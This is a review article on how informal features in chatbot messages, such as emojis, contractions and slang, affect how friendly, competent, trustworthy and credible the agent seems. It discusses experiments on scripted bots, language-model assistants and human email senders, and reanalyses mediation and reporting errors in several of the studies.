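# Informal and Formal Language in Conversational Agents: Effects on Perceived Friendliness and Credibility

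## Formal and informal language, and how friendliness and credibility are measured

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Older agents follow a script written by a designer, while newer ones run on large language models, programs that learn from text to compose their own replies. With either kind, the designer can make the wording more or less casual without changing the information. Researchers in communication, marketing and computing have run experiments mostly to find out whether casual wording makes an agent seem friendlier and whether it makes the agent seem less credible.

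A furniture shop's chatbot can confirm an order in formal or informal language and give the customer the same facts. A formal message might read: "Your order has been received. It will leave the warehouse as soon as possible. Would you like a text message on that day?" An informal one might read: "Awesome, we've got your order!!! It'll leave the warehouse ASAP 😊 Do you want a text on the day?"

| Feature | Formal message | Informal message |
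|---|---|---|
| Contraction | It will | It'll |
| Abbreviation | as soon as possible | ASAP |
| Active voice | Your order has been received | we've got your order |
| Exclamation marks | a full stop | !!! |
| Slang | nothing | Awesome |
| Emoji | nothing | 😊 |
| Present tense | Would you like | Do you want |

These features are slightly adapted from the list Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk used in *Too Informal?* (2020) to build formal and informal versions of a working customer-service bot. Their informal bot also put whole words in capitals ("THANKS") and imitated sounds ("woohoo"). Capitals, sounds, emoticons and repeated punctuation convey some of what face and voice convey in spoken conversation, while the other features are choices of words and grammar. Four of the eight features on their list have no formal equivalent, so the formal bot left them out. This affects how the experiments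 can be interpreted, because "Awesome" not only confirms an order casually but also expresses pleasure, which the formal message never does.

### Register and the scale of formality

In linguistics, a register is the variety of language people normally use in a given situation, such as an official notice or a chat between friends. *Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to chatbots and lists the circumstances that shape a register: the participants and their relationship, the channel, how much the wording is planned, the setting, the purpose and the topic. Formality is one property of a register. Formal language is careful and official, with full forms and standard punctuation, while informal language is casual and everyday.

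No sharp line divides formal from informal language. In 1961 the linguist Martin Joos described five styles of spoken English, from "frozen" (wording that never changes, as in a pledge) to "intimate" (the private talk of families). *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels and gives the same message at each. The informal version begins "LOL that was sooo weird", the casual version is "Hey, I'm not sure what happened, but it was quite weird", and the formal version is "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." On this scale, contractions and abbreviations are casual, while slang and emojis are informal. The underlying idea is that formal text uses more nouns, prepositions and articles, whose meaning stays much the same wherever they appear, while informal text uses more pronouns, verbs and interjections, whose meaning depends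 more on who is speaking and when.

An experiment that compares "formal" with "informal" therefore compares two points on a scale, and the distance between them varies from study to study. Yu and colleagues examined GYAFC, a standard collection of sentences for training programs to change the formality of a text. Human writers had produced its formal sentences by tidying up informal ones. A conventional classifier accepted 91.1% of these as formal, but when the language model GPT-4o judged a sample of 1,000 against a stricter definition, only 98 passed. The stricter definition is based on hedges, passive constructions and nouns made from verbs, and many correct service messages would probably fail it too. Still, the gap shows that "formal" often means only "more formal than the other version".

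Participants in the experiment by Liebrecht and colleagues rated how informal the two chatbots were on a seven-point scale. The informal bot scored 5.48 and the formal bot 3.78, just below the midpoint. The experiment therefore compared a clearly casual bot with a fairly neutral one, and a stiff, bureaucratic bot might have given a different result.

### Empathy, politeness and personalisation

Designers who want a friendlier agent rarely add only contractions. They may also have it sympathise, use the customer's name and thank people more often, and any effect could then come from any of these changes. Liebrecht and van der Weegen had this problem in 2019, when they compared a humanlike bot called Booky with a machinelike one called Bookbot. People liked the brand better after talking to Booky, but the two bots differed in 16 elements of language as well as in name and picture. The 2020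 experiment therefore varied only informality.

Empathy has two parts: working out what another person thinks or feels, and sharing the feeling. Neither needs casual language. "We regret the delay and understand the trouble it has caused you" is formal and sympathetic, while "Nope, still not here" is informal and unsympathetic. Politeness is also distinct from formality. "Could you pls send me the order number? Thx!" is casual but polite, and "Your request is denied" is formal but curt. Politeness and formality often occur together, though, because formal language tends to emphasise courtesy and social distance.

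Personalisation, which means fitting a message to what the agent knows about the user, is harder to keep out of a comparison between formal and informal language. Participants in the 2020 experiment thought the informal bot was more personalised than the formal one, although both had the same information about them. The researchers suspect this was because the informal bot used the active voice, which brings in words like "you" and "I". Personalisation can also make an agent seem warmer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom chatted with a live assistant built on the language model GPT-5.4. Some versions explained things by reference to the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. That change alone raised ratings of the assistant's warmth from 4.24 to 4.73 out of 7, without any emoji or friendly greetings.

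The same experiment had separate "warm" versions, which greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. Only the emojis count as informal language in the sense used here, because an agent can praise a question in formal language. Experiments on warm agents, which make up much of the recent work on language models, therefore only partly test the effects of informality.

Changing a sentence's formality can also unintentionally change its emotional tone. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o change the formality of sentences, their positive or negative sentiment shifted in 14% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the type of writing. Informal wording often expresses an opinion or mood that formal wording leaves out, so experimenters can reduce the overlap between formality and emotion but probably never remove it.

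### Why measures made for people apply to machines

Most questionnaires in this field come from research on how people judge other people. Researchers use them for chatbots based on the "computers are social actors" idea, which Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber set out in 1994. According to this idea, people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even when they know that computers are machines.

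The best-known evidence concerns politeness. After working with a computer, some people evaluated it on that same computer, and others did so on a different computer across the room or on paper. The questions and their order were identical, yet people rated the computer higher when they answered on that same computer, much as they might spare the feelings of a colleague who asked for feedback. A follow-up with a plainer, text-based machine found the same pattern.

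*Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), an early talk on these experiments, reported that even people who knew computers well applied another social rule to them, that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) found with 48 participants that a very small set of cues was enough to give a computer a "personality", and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human one. A few contractions and an emoji could therefore plausibly affect how people perceive an agent too.

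Researchers still use this idea from the 1990s. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) applies it to language models, while noting that calling them social actors does not imply that they are conscious. People treat computers socially in some respects, but this does not mean that every rule of human conversation carries over. Earlier research found that people considered a casual tone inappropriate when human staff of an unfamiliar brand used it, but Liebrecht and colleagues did not find this pattern with chatbots. Findings about human speakers can therefore suggest hypotheses about agents, but these need to be tested in experiments on agents.

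### What the questionnaires ask

The closest research term to friendliness is warmth, which is usually paired with competence. Both belong to the stereotype content model, a theory of how people see social groups. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that these views vary by warmth, or how friendly and well-meaning a group seems, and competence, or how able it seems. In a later review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick traced both dimensions to a social animal's need to know whether a stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions.

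The word "mixed" in the earlier title refers to how people often see a group as warm but incompetent, which goes with pity, or as competent but cold, which goes with envy. The model treats warmth and competence as separate dimensions, and people can score high on both. A designer might reasonably fear that a chatty agent will seem warm but incompetent, but the model does not make that inevitable.

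Researchers also measure related qualities. Participants mostly answer on a seven-point scale, and researchers usually average several items for each quality so that the wording of any one item matters less.

| Measure | What it captures | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | How friendly and well-meaning the agent seems | "The answers the assistant gave were friendly" (Yazan and colleagues) |
| Competence | How able and knowledgeable it seems | "This assistant is good at its job" (invented) |
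| Social presence | The feeling of contact with someone, as opposed to operating a machine | "I felt a sense of human contact" (Liebrecht and colleagues) |
| Credibility | How believable the agent or its information seems, usually as expertise plus honesty | "This assistant is an expert on deliveries" (invented) |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on the agent | "I feel secure about relying on this assistant for my decision" (Yazan and colleagues) |
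| Appropriateness | How well the language matches what the user expects in that role and setting | The brand communicates as I expect it to (paraphrased from Liebrecht and colleagues) |

The names of these scales are a poor guide to their content. The social presence scale in the 2020 experiment has an item about "human warmth", so a bot that seems warm will score well on it almost by definition. Yazan and colleagues measured "competent trust", but its three items cover whether the assistant is unbiased, honest and of integrity, not whether it is knowledgeable. The way credibility is measured also varies. Chaves and colleagues, who understand it as believability and competence, had participants choose the more credible of two answers. This method shows which answer seemed more credible, but not whether people found either of them believable.

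Credibility also overlaps with both dimensions of the stereotype content model, warmth and competence. Its expertise component is close to competence, while its honesty component has more to do with good intentions and so with warmth. A casual agent could in principle seem more honest but less expert, and a single credibility score would hide both changes.

### Why trust is a poor substitute for credibility

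Many experiments on language models measure trust but not credibility. The two overlap, though trust has more than one source. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust in people and machines, traces it to whether a system does what its users need and whether it seems to mean well by them. Psychologists also separate cognitive trust, based on judged competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on an emotional bond. According to *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), these two kinds of trust are highly correlated but distinguishable. Someone can therefore come to trust an agent more without thinking it more expert.

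*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) shows something close to this with a live chatbot. The researchers instructed the language model Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and separately varied its competence across the same three levels. Each of the 58 participants talked to all nine versions. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.60 points. The researchers found no sign that the gain from warmth depended on how competent the bot was.

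Two details weaken the result a little. The instructions to the model described warmth as including "trustworthiness", so the experimenters were partly manipulating the outcome they meant to measure. Warmth also raised perceived competence by 0.40 points from the lowest level to the highest, so some of the extra trust may have come from people thinking the friendlier bot was more competent. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), by the same three researchers as *Personalized to Persuade*, cites a more troubling case, in which users put more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser although its advice was objectively worse.

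Warmth does not always raise trust. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, friendly greetings, praise and emojis raised perceived warmth from 4.49 to 5.41 but did not detectably change scores on either of two trust scales. They suggest that the neutral assistant may already have been warm enough. Their trust items were also more specific than the single question that Kadambi and colleagues asked, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", which people could answer according to how much they liked the AI in general. Because a rise in trust alone cannot show whether an agent has kept its credibility, researchers have to ask participants directly about its expertise and honesty.

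### Total, direct and indirect effects

Many of these experiments also use mediation analysis to try to explain how informal language produces its effects. This method splits the effect of a manipulation into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the remainder.

Suppose that 200 customers talk to a shop's bot, half of them to an informal version and half to a formal one, and then rate the service out of 7. The informal group gives an average of 5.0 and the formal group 5.2. The total effect of informality is the plain difference, −0.2. Now suppose the informal group also reports 1 point more social presence, and that among customers who had the same version, each extra point of social presence goes with a service rating 0.4 points higher. The indirect effect is the product of those two steps, 1 × 0.4 = +0.4. The direct effect is whatever remains once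 social presence is held constant:

total effect (−0.2) = direct effect (−0.6) + indirect effect (+0.4)

Feeling more human raised the informal bot's service ratings, but something else lowered them by more, perhaps that it seemed unprofessional. A shop that switched to the informal bot would therefore end up with slightly less satisfied customers, even though it would be accurate to report the indirect effect as "informal language improves service ratings through social presence."

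The 2020 experiment found a very similar pattern. Its 122 participants each had three conversations with a live, scripted furniture bot. Informal language raised social presence by 0.83 points, and each additional point of social presence was associated with a 0.27-point higher rating of the interaction, giving an indirect effect of +0.22. The direct effect was −0.48 and the total effect −0.26. The total effect was not statistically significant, meaning that a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Liebrecht and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis was supported because the indirect effect was positive and significant. They were right about the indirect effect, but people who talked to the informal bot did not rate the interaction any higher.

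The indirect effect is also the less reliable of these figures. Participants were randomly assigned to a bot, so the total effect is a fair comparison between the two bots, but they were not assigned to a level of social presence. Someone in a good mood may report both more human contact and a better interaction, and the analysis would count that correlation as part of the indirect effect.

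## The view that informal language builds rapport at no cost to credibility

Some researchers and designers expect informal language to make an agent more likeable without making it less credible. They reason that casual wording makes a chatbot feel more like a person, and that this leads people to judge the conversation, the agent and the company behind it more favorably. On this view, credibility should rise too, or at least not fall.

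Some evidence suggests that the feeling of contact carries over to other judgements. Araujo (2018), in *Living up to the chatbot hype*, lists earlier studies in which social presence predicted trust in a website's information, trust in programs that recommend products, and willingness to buy online. Companies also have a commercial reason to hope the view is right. In a 2018 industry survey cited by Liebrecht and colleagues, a quarter of chatbot users said they avoided chatbots because the bots could not chat in a friendly manner. Emojis look like an easy remedy, since they express a feeling in a single character. Yu and Zhao (2023) ran three experiments on whether emojis make customers more satisfied.

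Most of the experiments behind this view measured friendliness, social presence or opinions of the company, and only a few measured how credible people found the agent.

### Emma and ChatBotX

Araujo's participants used a messaging window to talk to a live bot and change the delivery address of an imaginary flower order. The final sample included 175 of the 207 people who took part. Some talked to "Emma", which used informal language, and were expected to open with "hello" and close with "goodbye". The others talked to "ChatBotX", which used formal, computer-like language and responded to "start" and "quit". Across both bots, 91% of the participants succeeded in changing the address.

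Afterwards, people rated how well the words "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described the bot. Emma scored 1.39 points higher than ChatBotX for friendliness on a ten-point scale, a large difference. People also rated Emma 1.17 points more humanlike on a seven-point scale.

Overall, though, Emma did not reliably increase social presence. Araujo suggests that exchanging messages in a chat window may be enough on its own to make people feel they are in contact with someone. Emma's users were slightly more satisfied (by 0.30 points out of 7) and had a slightly better attitude to the company (by 0.21), but differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

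Araujo does report one clear gain for the company. Emma's users agreed more with statements such as "I feel like [Company Name] actually cares about me", by 0.53 points, and about half of this gain came through social presence. A precise estimate of that half is hard to explain if, as the other figures suggest, Emma did not reliably raise social presence. The standard error, which indicates how far chance could shift an estimate, is 0.04 for this result but 0.18 and 0.19 for the other two ratings of the company, although the same people gave all three on similar scales. The result may contain a reporting error, so it only weakly supports the view.

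The way the agent was described beforehand also affected its scores. Half of the participants read that it used artificial intelligence and machine learning, and the other half read only that it was a "virtual agent". The AI description lowered ChatBotX's friendliness score by 1.29 points and its social presence score by 0.95, but made no reliable difference to Emma's scores. Among participants who read the AI description, Emma scored 1.03 points higher than ChatBotX on social presence. Casual wording may therefore help most when people think of the agent as a machine. Today's users are probably more like this half of the sample, since most of them know that chatbots run on AI.

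It is unclear how much of this came from informal language, because Emma also had a woman's name and a more human way of starting and ending the conversation. Liebrecht and colleagues later pointed out that Araujo had not specified how the informal and formal wording differed. Araujo also did not measure credibility, so Emma could have seemed friendlier but less expert without the results showing it.

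### The furniture-shop experiment

Liebrecht and colleagues tested the effect of informality by itself. They collected their data in November and December 2019, presented the results in 2020 and published the final version in 2021. The formal and informal versions of their live bots differed only in the eight features listed in the previous section, such as the use of "ASAP". In a 2 by 2 design, each bot was either formal or informal and worked for either a well-known furniture brand or a fictional shop, Interiordreams.com.

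The study had 122 participants, with 26 to 34 in each version. Their average age was 26, and two thirds had a degree. The researchers recruited most of them through their own social media posts and emails. In three short conversations, participants ordered furniture or changed an order by typing or pressing reply buttons. They then rated the quality of the interaction and their attitude to the brand, including whether it was likeable and respectful.

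Each additional point of social presence went with a brand rating 0.24 points higher, so the informal bot's gain of 0.83 points in social presence gives an indirect effect of about +0.20 on the brand rating.

| Outcome (seven-point scale) | Indirect effect, through social presence | Direct effect | Total effect | Approximate 95% range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of interaction | +0.22 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.7 to +0.2 |
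| Attitude to the brand | +0.20 | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.2 to +0.4 |

(The brand figures do not add up exactly because of rounding, and the ranges follow from the published standard errors.)

Neither total effect was statistically significant, but informality may still have done harm. The range for its effect on interaction quality runs from a loss of more than half a point to a small gain, and 122 people were too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

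The researchers had predicted only that social presence would mediate the effect of informal language, so they could confirm their hypothesis whatever the total effect was. But they also advise designers to add informal elements because the extra social presence can improve the interaction and people's attitude to the brand. For that advice, the total effect matters more, because a company has to add the emoticons, capitals and slang that produce social presence, and these may also affect customers in other ways.

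Customers seem to have disliked something about the informal language, because its direct effect on their rating of the interaction was negative and significant. Lower perceived appropriateness may explain this. Each additional point of appropriateness went with a 0.67-point better rating of the interaction, a much stronger association than the one for social presence. The published coefficients imply that informal language lowered appropriateness by about 0.55 points for the fictional shop but only 0.08 for the well-known brand, a difference in the same direction as Gretry and colleagues found for messages from human staff. With appropriateness held constant, the informal bot's overall disadvantage shrinks from 0.26 points to 0.04.

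So nearly the whole shortfall could be due to people feeling that the tone was out of place. But the differences in appropriateness were not significant, and Liebrecht and colleagues concluded that people did not find the informal bot inappropriate. They suspect that customers had not yet talked to enough chatbots to form expectations about how one should write. That was a reasonable guess in 2019 but is less likely to be true now.

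The direct effect may also exaggerate the harm, because it compares customers who reported equal social presence but may have differed in other ways. A formal bot offers few signs of humanity, so customers who felt as much human contact with it as others felt with a bot that writes "woohoo" may be easier to please. Part of the 0.48 points could then reflect a difference between the customers rather than the wording.

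The experiment is good evidence that informal language makes a bot feel more human, but it cannot show that the bot remains equally believable, because the questionnaire did not cover credibility, expertise or honesty.

### Studies that measured credibility, competence or trust

The most direct support for this view comes from an experiment by Beattie, Edwards and Edwards (2020), in which emojis increased the sender's perceived credibility. People observed chat conversations and gave their impressions of a sender, which was either a human or a chatbot and used either emojis or words alone. They also rated emoji users as more socially attractive and more competent at communicating online. They rated chatbots that used emojis much like humans who did.

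The emoji experiment gives this view only narrow support, because it measured competence as skill at communicating through a computer, which is different from knowing the answer. In a 2026 conference paper, Saavedra, Chocarro and colleagues divide a chatbot's competence into cognitive, social and emotional kinds. In their experiments, social and emotional wording improved the corresponding kinds of competence, while cognitive competence depended on the context. A bot can evidently seem better at conversation without seeming more knowledgeable. The participants in the emoji experiment were also observers with no problem to solve, and they might have been more critical if they had needed the answer.

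An earlier experiment on human text messages, reported in Beattie's (2017) master's thesis, *Interpersonal Impressions of Emoji Use in Computer-Mediated Decision Making*, also found that emojis made senders seem more competent at communicating. It found no significant effect on attractiveness or credibility, which Beattie thought might be due to the sample size. The later experiment did find a gain in credibility, and neither found a loss.

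The view holds if informal language makes an agent seem warmer without making it seem less competent. Heppner and colleagues (2024) came close to finding this in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*. Their 168 participants read short chatbot messages rather than talking to a live agent. Sociable cues clearly affected how warm and humanlike the chatbots seemed, but had no detectable effect on perceived competence or trust. Cues of responsiveness partly cancelled the effects of the sociable cues, so the benefit may depend on what else a message contains.

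Trust has also increased in some experiments. Pezenka, Aunimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emotionality in Task-Oriented Chatbots*, added short positive expressions and emojis to the replies of a chatbot that helped people complete a task. Users found this version more trustworthy than the neutral one, were more satisfied with it and spent longer talking to it. FHWien der WKW, the Austrian university where three of the four researchers work, titled its news release *"Emotional chatbots" create trust* (2024).

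This experiment tested emotion at least as much as informality, and a rise in trust does not show how credibility changed. The longer conversations are also hard to interpret, since people may keep talking to a task bot because they enjoy it or because the task is taking longer.

Informal language may make users less willing to use a chatbot even when it does not affect their trust. *Assessing the impact of emojis in personality-imbued chatbots* (2025) reports a study in which 153 university students used four versions of an academic advising bot. Two versions had a conscientious personality and two an extroverted one, and one of each pair used emojis. The emojis reduced students' intention to use the bots but did not change how much students trusted them or how authentic they found them.

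For agents built on language models, the closest test is the 2026 experiment by Yazan and colleagues. It found more warmth and no detectable change in trust, which fits the view, although informal language was only part of what they varied. Other work on language models changes the emotional tone more broadly. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compared two support bots with 30 participants, mostly friends and family of the researchers. One bot adjusted its tone to the emotion in each user's message, and the other had instructions to remain stoic and focus on the problem. This comparison can show whether people value a sympathetic reply, but it doesn't isolate the effect of informal language, since both bots could have used contractions and abbreviations to the same extent.

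### Brands that people already distrust

Nguyen, Ferm and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbots in frontline services and customer experience*, found both a gain and a loss in competence. In two experiments, Americans read a scripted chat between a customer looking for a winter jacket and an online shop's sales agent. In one version the agent used emojis and showed empathy, and in the other it did neither. Readers found the first version friendlier and clearly less formal.

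The first experiment had 318 participants and used a fictional shop. When the agent's picture was a computer-generated avatar, friendlier wording, with emojis and empathy, raised its perceived competence from 8.47 to 8.96, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). When the picture was a photograph of a person, the wording made no reliable difference (8.96 without emojis and empathy, 8.69 with them). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people examine an agent's words more closely when they think it is a machine.

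The second experiment, with 361 participants, used two real clothing brands and made clear that the agent was a chatbot. In a preliminary test, people had given H&M 6.39 out of 10 for credibility and Forever 21 only 3.08. The wording had these effects on the chatbot's perceived competence:

| Brand | Without emojis and empathy | With emojis and empathy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H&M (more credible) | 7.94 | 8.12 | +0.18, not significant |
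| Forever 21 (less credible) | 8.09 | 7.36 | −0.73, significant |

For the brand that people distrusted, humanlike wording made the chatbot seem less competent. Nguyen and colleagues' abstract reports the opposite, a positive effect that is significant only when brand credibility is low. But both their averages and their mediation analysis show a drop in perceived competence, which in the mediation analysis went with lower authenticity and less interest in dealing with the brand. They also advise less credible brands to avoid emojis. The abstract appears to be wrong, and readers who rely on it will think the experiment supports using emojis for distrusted brands, where they did harm.

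The paper contains other slips. The figures meant to show that participants found H&M more credible than Forever 21 are identical to those for the difference in formality, down to the third decimal place of the test statistic, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. Some of the wording checks in the first experiment imply about 480 participants instead of 318. These slips don't overturn the main result, but they are a reason to want a replication before giving it much weight.

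Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to how carefully people read. They argue that customers who trust a brand assume it will perform as promised and give little attention to how its chatbot writes, while customers who doubt the brand read more closely and become suspicious when a chatbot imitates a human. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure attention or suspicion, and the two brands differ in more than credibility. The friendlier chatbot also combined emojis with empathy, so it is impossible to tell which of them people objected to.

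In this experiment, the researchers varied the brand's credibility by choosing two companies, but they did not ask how credible the chatbot was. However, perceived competence is close to the expertise part of credibility, and here it fell by 0.73 points because of wording that readers found friendlier. Informal, sympathetic language may therefore do little harm to an agent's credibility when people already trust the company it represents, and more when they do not yet trust it.

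## The view that informal language costs an agent authority

Many researchers, and most guides to business writing, argue that the cues that make a sender seem friendly also make the sender seem less expert or less careful. On this view, an emoji that makes an agent seem warmer also makes it seem less competent.

People who hold this view give several reasons. A smiley can look childish or make the writer seem to struggle to put things into words. Texting abbreviations may suggest that the writer couldn't be bothered to type the whole word. People also think less of someone whose display of emotion seems out of place, and smileys easily seem out of place at work. Munter, Rogers and Rymer warned in 2003, before the experiments, that emoticons may harm a sender's credibility in business correspondence. Even so, Skovholt and colleagues found in 2014 that 17.7% of the work emails they examined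 contained at least one emoticon.

Researchers cite both losses of credibility and failures to gain it in support of this view, but only a loss is a trade-off. Suppose a plainly worded bot scores 5 out of 7 for competence. If adding emojis lowers the score to 4.5, the bot has lost credibility. If the score stays at 5 while warmth rises, the bot has kept its credibility, which should please a designer who only wanted it to be friendlier.

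### Smileys in messages from people

The best evidence that informal language reduces authority comes from research on human senders. In *The Dark Side of a Smiley*, Glikson, Cheshin and van Kleef (2018) ran three experiments on first impressions at work. In the first, 203 students at the University of Amsterdam imagined joining a project with teammates from other countries. Some saw a photograph of a teammate with a neutral or smiling face. Others read a short greeting from "Alex" with either two smileys or none.

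The smile in the photograph raised warmth ratings from 4.26 to 5.30 and competence ratings from 4.66 to 5.12 on seven-point scales. The smileys lowered competence ratings by about half a point, and their effect on warmth ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

The second experiment used similar emails with 90 people of 29 nationalities, recruited for their experience with global teams. In the third, 85 Americans read an email in which a new employee asked an administrative assistant where an event would take place. The emails differed only in their use of smileys and in whether the event was a staff meeting or a social gathering.

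| Experiment and message | Warmth, without → with smileys | Competence, without → with smileys |
|---|---|---|
| 1: greeting to a student project team | 4.37 → 4.74 | 5.45 → 4.94 |
| 2: greeting to a global team | 4.28 → 4.36 | 5.10 → 4.79 |
| 3: question about a staff meeting | 5.82 → 5.64 | 5.64 → 4.91 |
| 3: question about a social gathering | 5.38 → 6.06 | 4.98 → 5.02 |

Smileys significantly lowered perceived competence in every case except the social gathering, the only case where they significantly raised perceived warmth. Glikson and colleagues concluded that a smiley does not have the same effect as a smile, at least between strangers at work.

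These experiments tested smileys rather than informal language in general. In the first, both versions of Alex's greeting began "Hi guys" and suggested "starting asap". The version without smileys still received the highest competence rating of the four conditions, above even the smiling photograph. A contraction or an abbreviation therefore doesn't prevent a writer from seeming competent, but without a formal greeting for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the casual wording lowered Alex's rating.

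The second experiment also tested for a practical effect by asking people to reply to the email. Replies averaged 35 words when the email had smileys and 46 when it didn't. Glikson and colleagues took the shorter replies to mean that people shared less information, and they attributed part of the gap to lower perceived competence. The size of that part is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 5.8 words. Word count is also a crude measure, because a short reply can contain everything the other person needs.

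Glikson and colleagues attributed the losses to a drop in perceived appropriateness. Smileys lowered the appropriateness rating of the question about the staff meeting from 5.94 to 4.83 but hardly affected the rating of the question about the social gathering. On their account, informal cues reduce perceived competence only where they break the norms of the setting.

The support for that explanation is thin. Each version of the email in the third experiment had only about 21 readers, and several of the published p-values are smaller than their test statistics imply. The key result, that the effect of smileys on competence depends on the setting, has a published p-value of .001, but its test statistic corresponds to about .02. For warmth, the published .058 should be about .13. The competence result also depends a good deal on the emails without smileys. In those emails, the sender who asked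 about the social gathering scored 0.66 points lower than the one who asked about the staff meeting, while the sender who used smileys scored about the same in both settings.

In *The Dark Versus Bright Side of a Smiley*, Lai and Mayiwar (2023) ran a preregistered replication of the third experiment with 847 people, ten times as many as in the original. Smileys lowered perceived competence and raised perceived warmth at both formal and informal events, and the results did not support the explanation based on appropriateness.

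The replication contradicts the original paper's account of when smileys do harm, but it is the best evidence in this literature for the trade-off itself. It also shows why finding no loss in a small experiment is weak evidence that there is none. With 21 readers per version, the original result for the social gathering was compatible with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of about the same size. Glikson and colleagues could easily have missed a real loss there, and Lai and Mayiwar's result suggests that they did.

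### Who sees the loss

Average ratings can show a trade-off between warmth and competence even if no individual reader perceives one. *Service with emoticons* (Li, Chan and Kim, 2019) studied customers' reactions to human service employees who used emoticons. Customers with a communal outlook, who expect the other side to care about them as a friend would, were more likely to infer warmth and so were more satisfied. Customers with an exchange outlook, who expect fair service for their money, were more likely to infer low competence and so were less satisfied. Hong Kong Baptist University, where Li and Chan worked, left out this difference between customers when it summarised the result as staff seeming warmer but less competent when they used emoticons.

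If that is right, an emoticon makes an employee seem friendlier to some customers and less competent to others. The same emoticon could then help or hurt a company depending on its customers, and an average across all of them would hide this. Li, Chan and Kim also tested unsatisfactory service and employees who do more than their job requires, because they expected such situations to make one outlook or the other more prominent.

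The same trade-off appears outside text. *Smile Big or Not?* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2017) found that consumers judged a marketer with a broad smile to be warmer but less competent than one with a slight smile. This fits with Glikson and colleagues' first experiment, in which people in photographs seemed both warmer and more competent with a smile than with a neutral face. Some friendliness may make a person seem more competent, but a lot of it may make them seem less so.

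No amount of smileys seems to be safe, at least in work email. In a pilot study, Glikson and colleagues showed 171 people an email with zero to four smileys. One smiley made the email seem less appropriate, a second made no further difference, and a third made it seem even less appropriate. The pilot did not measure competence, so we can infer little from it about how many smileys make a sender seem less able.

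A study from the University of Ottawa is harder to interpret, and news reports have made it sound more decisive than it is. In *Emojis at Work*, Courtice, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) had 243 people read simulated workplace instant messages and rate the sender's competence and the appropriateness of the message. Each message was a positive, neutral or negative sentence with a grinning face, an angry face or no emoji. The participants were all undergraduates, according to CP24's *Should you add an angry face to a workplace email* (2026), so many may have had little office experience.

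The University of Ottawa's news release calls messages without emojis "clearly the winner" because they made the sender seem more competent and professional. But the paper's abstract reports that positive emojis enhanced perceived competence when they accompanied positive or neutral sentences. Both could be true if, as Nautilus' *This is how people who use emojis at work are perceived* (2026) reports, positive emojis improved perceived competence only in comparison with negative ones. Positive emojis would then do less harm than negative ones but still be no better than plain text.

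The study's firmest result is that negative emojis lowered perceived competence, especially next to a positive or neutral sentence. This is also its least useful result for chatbots, since few companies would let a service bot send customers an angry face. The grinning face is closer to what real bots use, and it is doubtful that it lowers perceived competence. Messages with positive emojis ranked alongside messages with none for appropriateness. The study did not measure warmth, so it could not have found a trade-off between warmth and competence.

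The release's warning about positive emojis does matter for bots that have to give bad news. Positive emojis did not soften negative messages, and the release suggests that they may make the sender seem insincere or dishonest, which would damage the honesty part of credibility. But the experiment measured only competence and appropriateness, so the point about dishonesty is an interpretation rather than a finding.

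Some readers' reactions do not fit the predicted trade-off between warmth and competence. In *On the hazards of the technology age* (2026), men who read a leader's emails found the leader more likeable and more effective when the emails contained emojis, while women found the same leader less effective and no more likeable. The average effect of emojis can therefore depend heavily on who takes part in the experiment.

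### Whether the loss carries over to bots

Informal language may damage a bot's authority less than a person's. A smiley in an email is evidence of the writer's judgment, because the writer chose to include it. A smiley in a chatbot's message mostly reflects what the company's designers thought customers would like, which has little to do with whether the bot can find the right order. But customers who already doubt that a machine can help them may see a cheerful emoji as a substitute for ability.

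In three experiments reported in *Emojifying chatbot interactions*, Yu and Zhao found that emojis made chatbots seem warmer and that this warmth increased satisfaction with the service. The emojis did "not necessarily" make the chatbots seem more competent. People sometimes cite this result as support for a trade-off between warmth and competence, but it doesn't show that emojis made the chatbots seem less competent.

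Yu and Zhao found that emojis added less warmth to chatbots than to humans. This may be because people read an emoji as a sign of feeling and doubt that a program has feelings to show. If people discount the friendly meaning of a bot's emoji, they may also discount what it implies about competence, so both the gain in warmth and the loss in perceived competence would be smaller for bots. The results of these three experiments don't settle whether this is true.

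The warmth gain was also more apparent for pre-programmed chatbots than for highly autonomous ones, perhaps because users imagine a human author behind a scripted message and credit that author for the friendliness. Language models more closely resemble the autonomous bots, so the gain may be less apparent for them.

In chatbot studies, Beattie and colleagues found a gain in credibility, while Nguyen and colleagues found a loss of competence for a distrusted brand. The evidence for a loss with chatbots is therefore less solid than the evidence Lai and Mayiwar found in human email.

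The most relevant evidence on a language model comes from Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots in mental Health*. They showed 394 people in the United States and 401 in China transcripts of a person discussing mental health with ChatGPT. According to Petrova (2026), in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, the researchers took the person's opening messages from posts on Reddit and a Chinese support forum. The person either shared painful feelings or asked practical questions about anxiety and depression. ChatGPT replied either with emojis or in plain text, and the exchange either ended after one reply or continued with follow-up questions.

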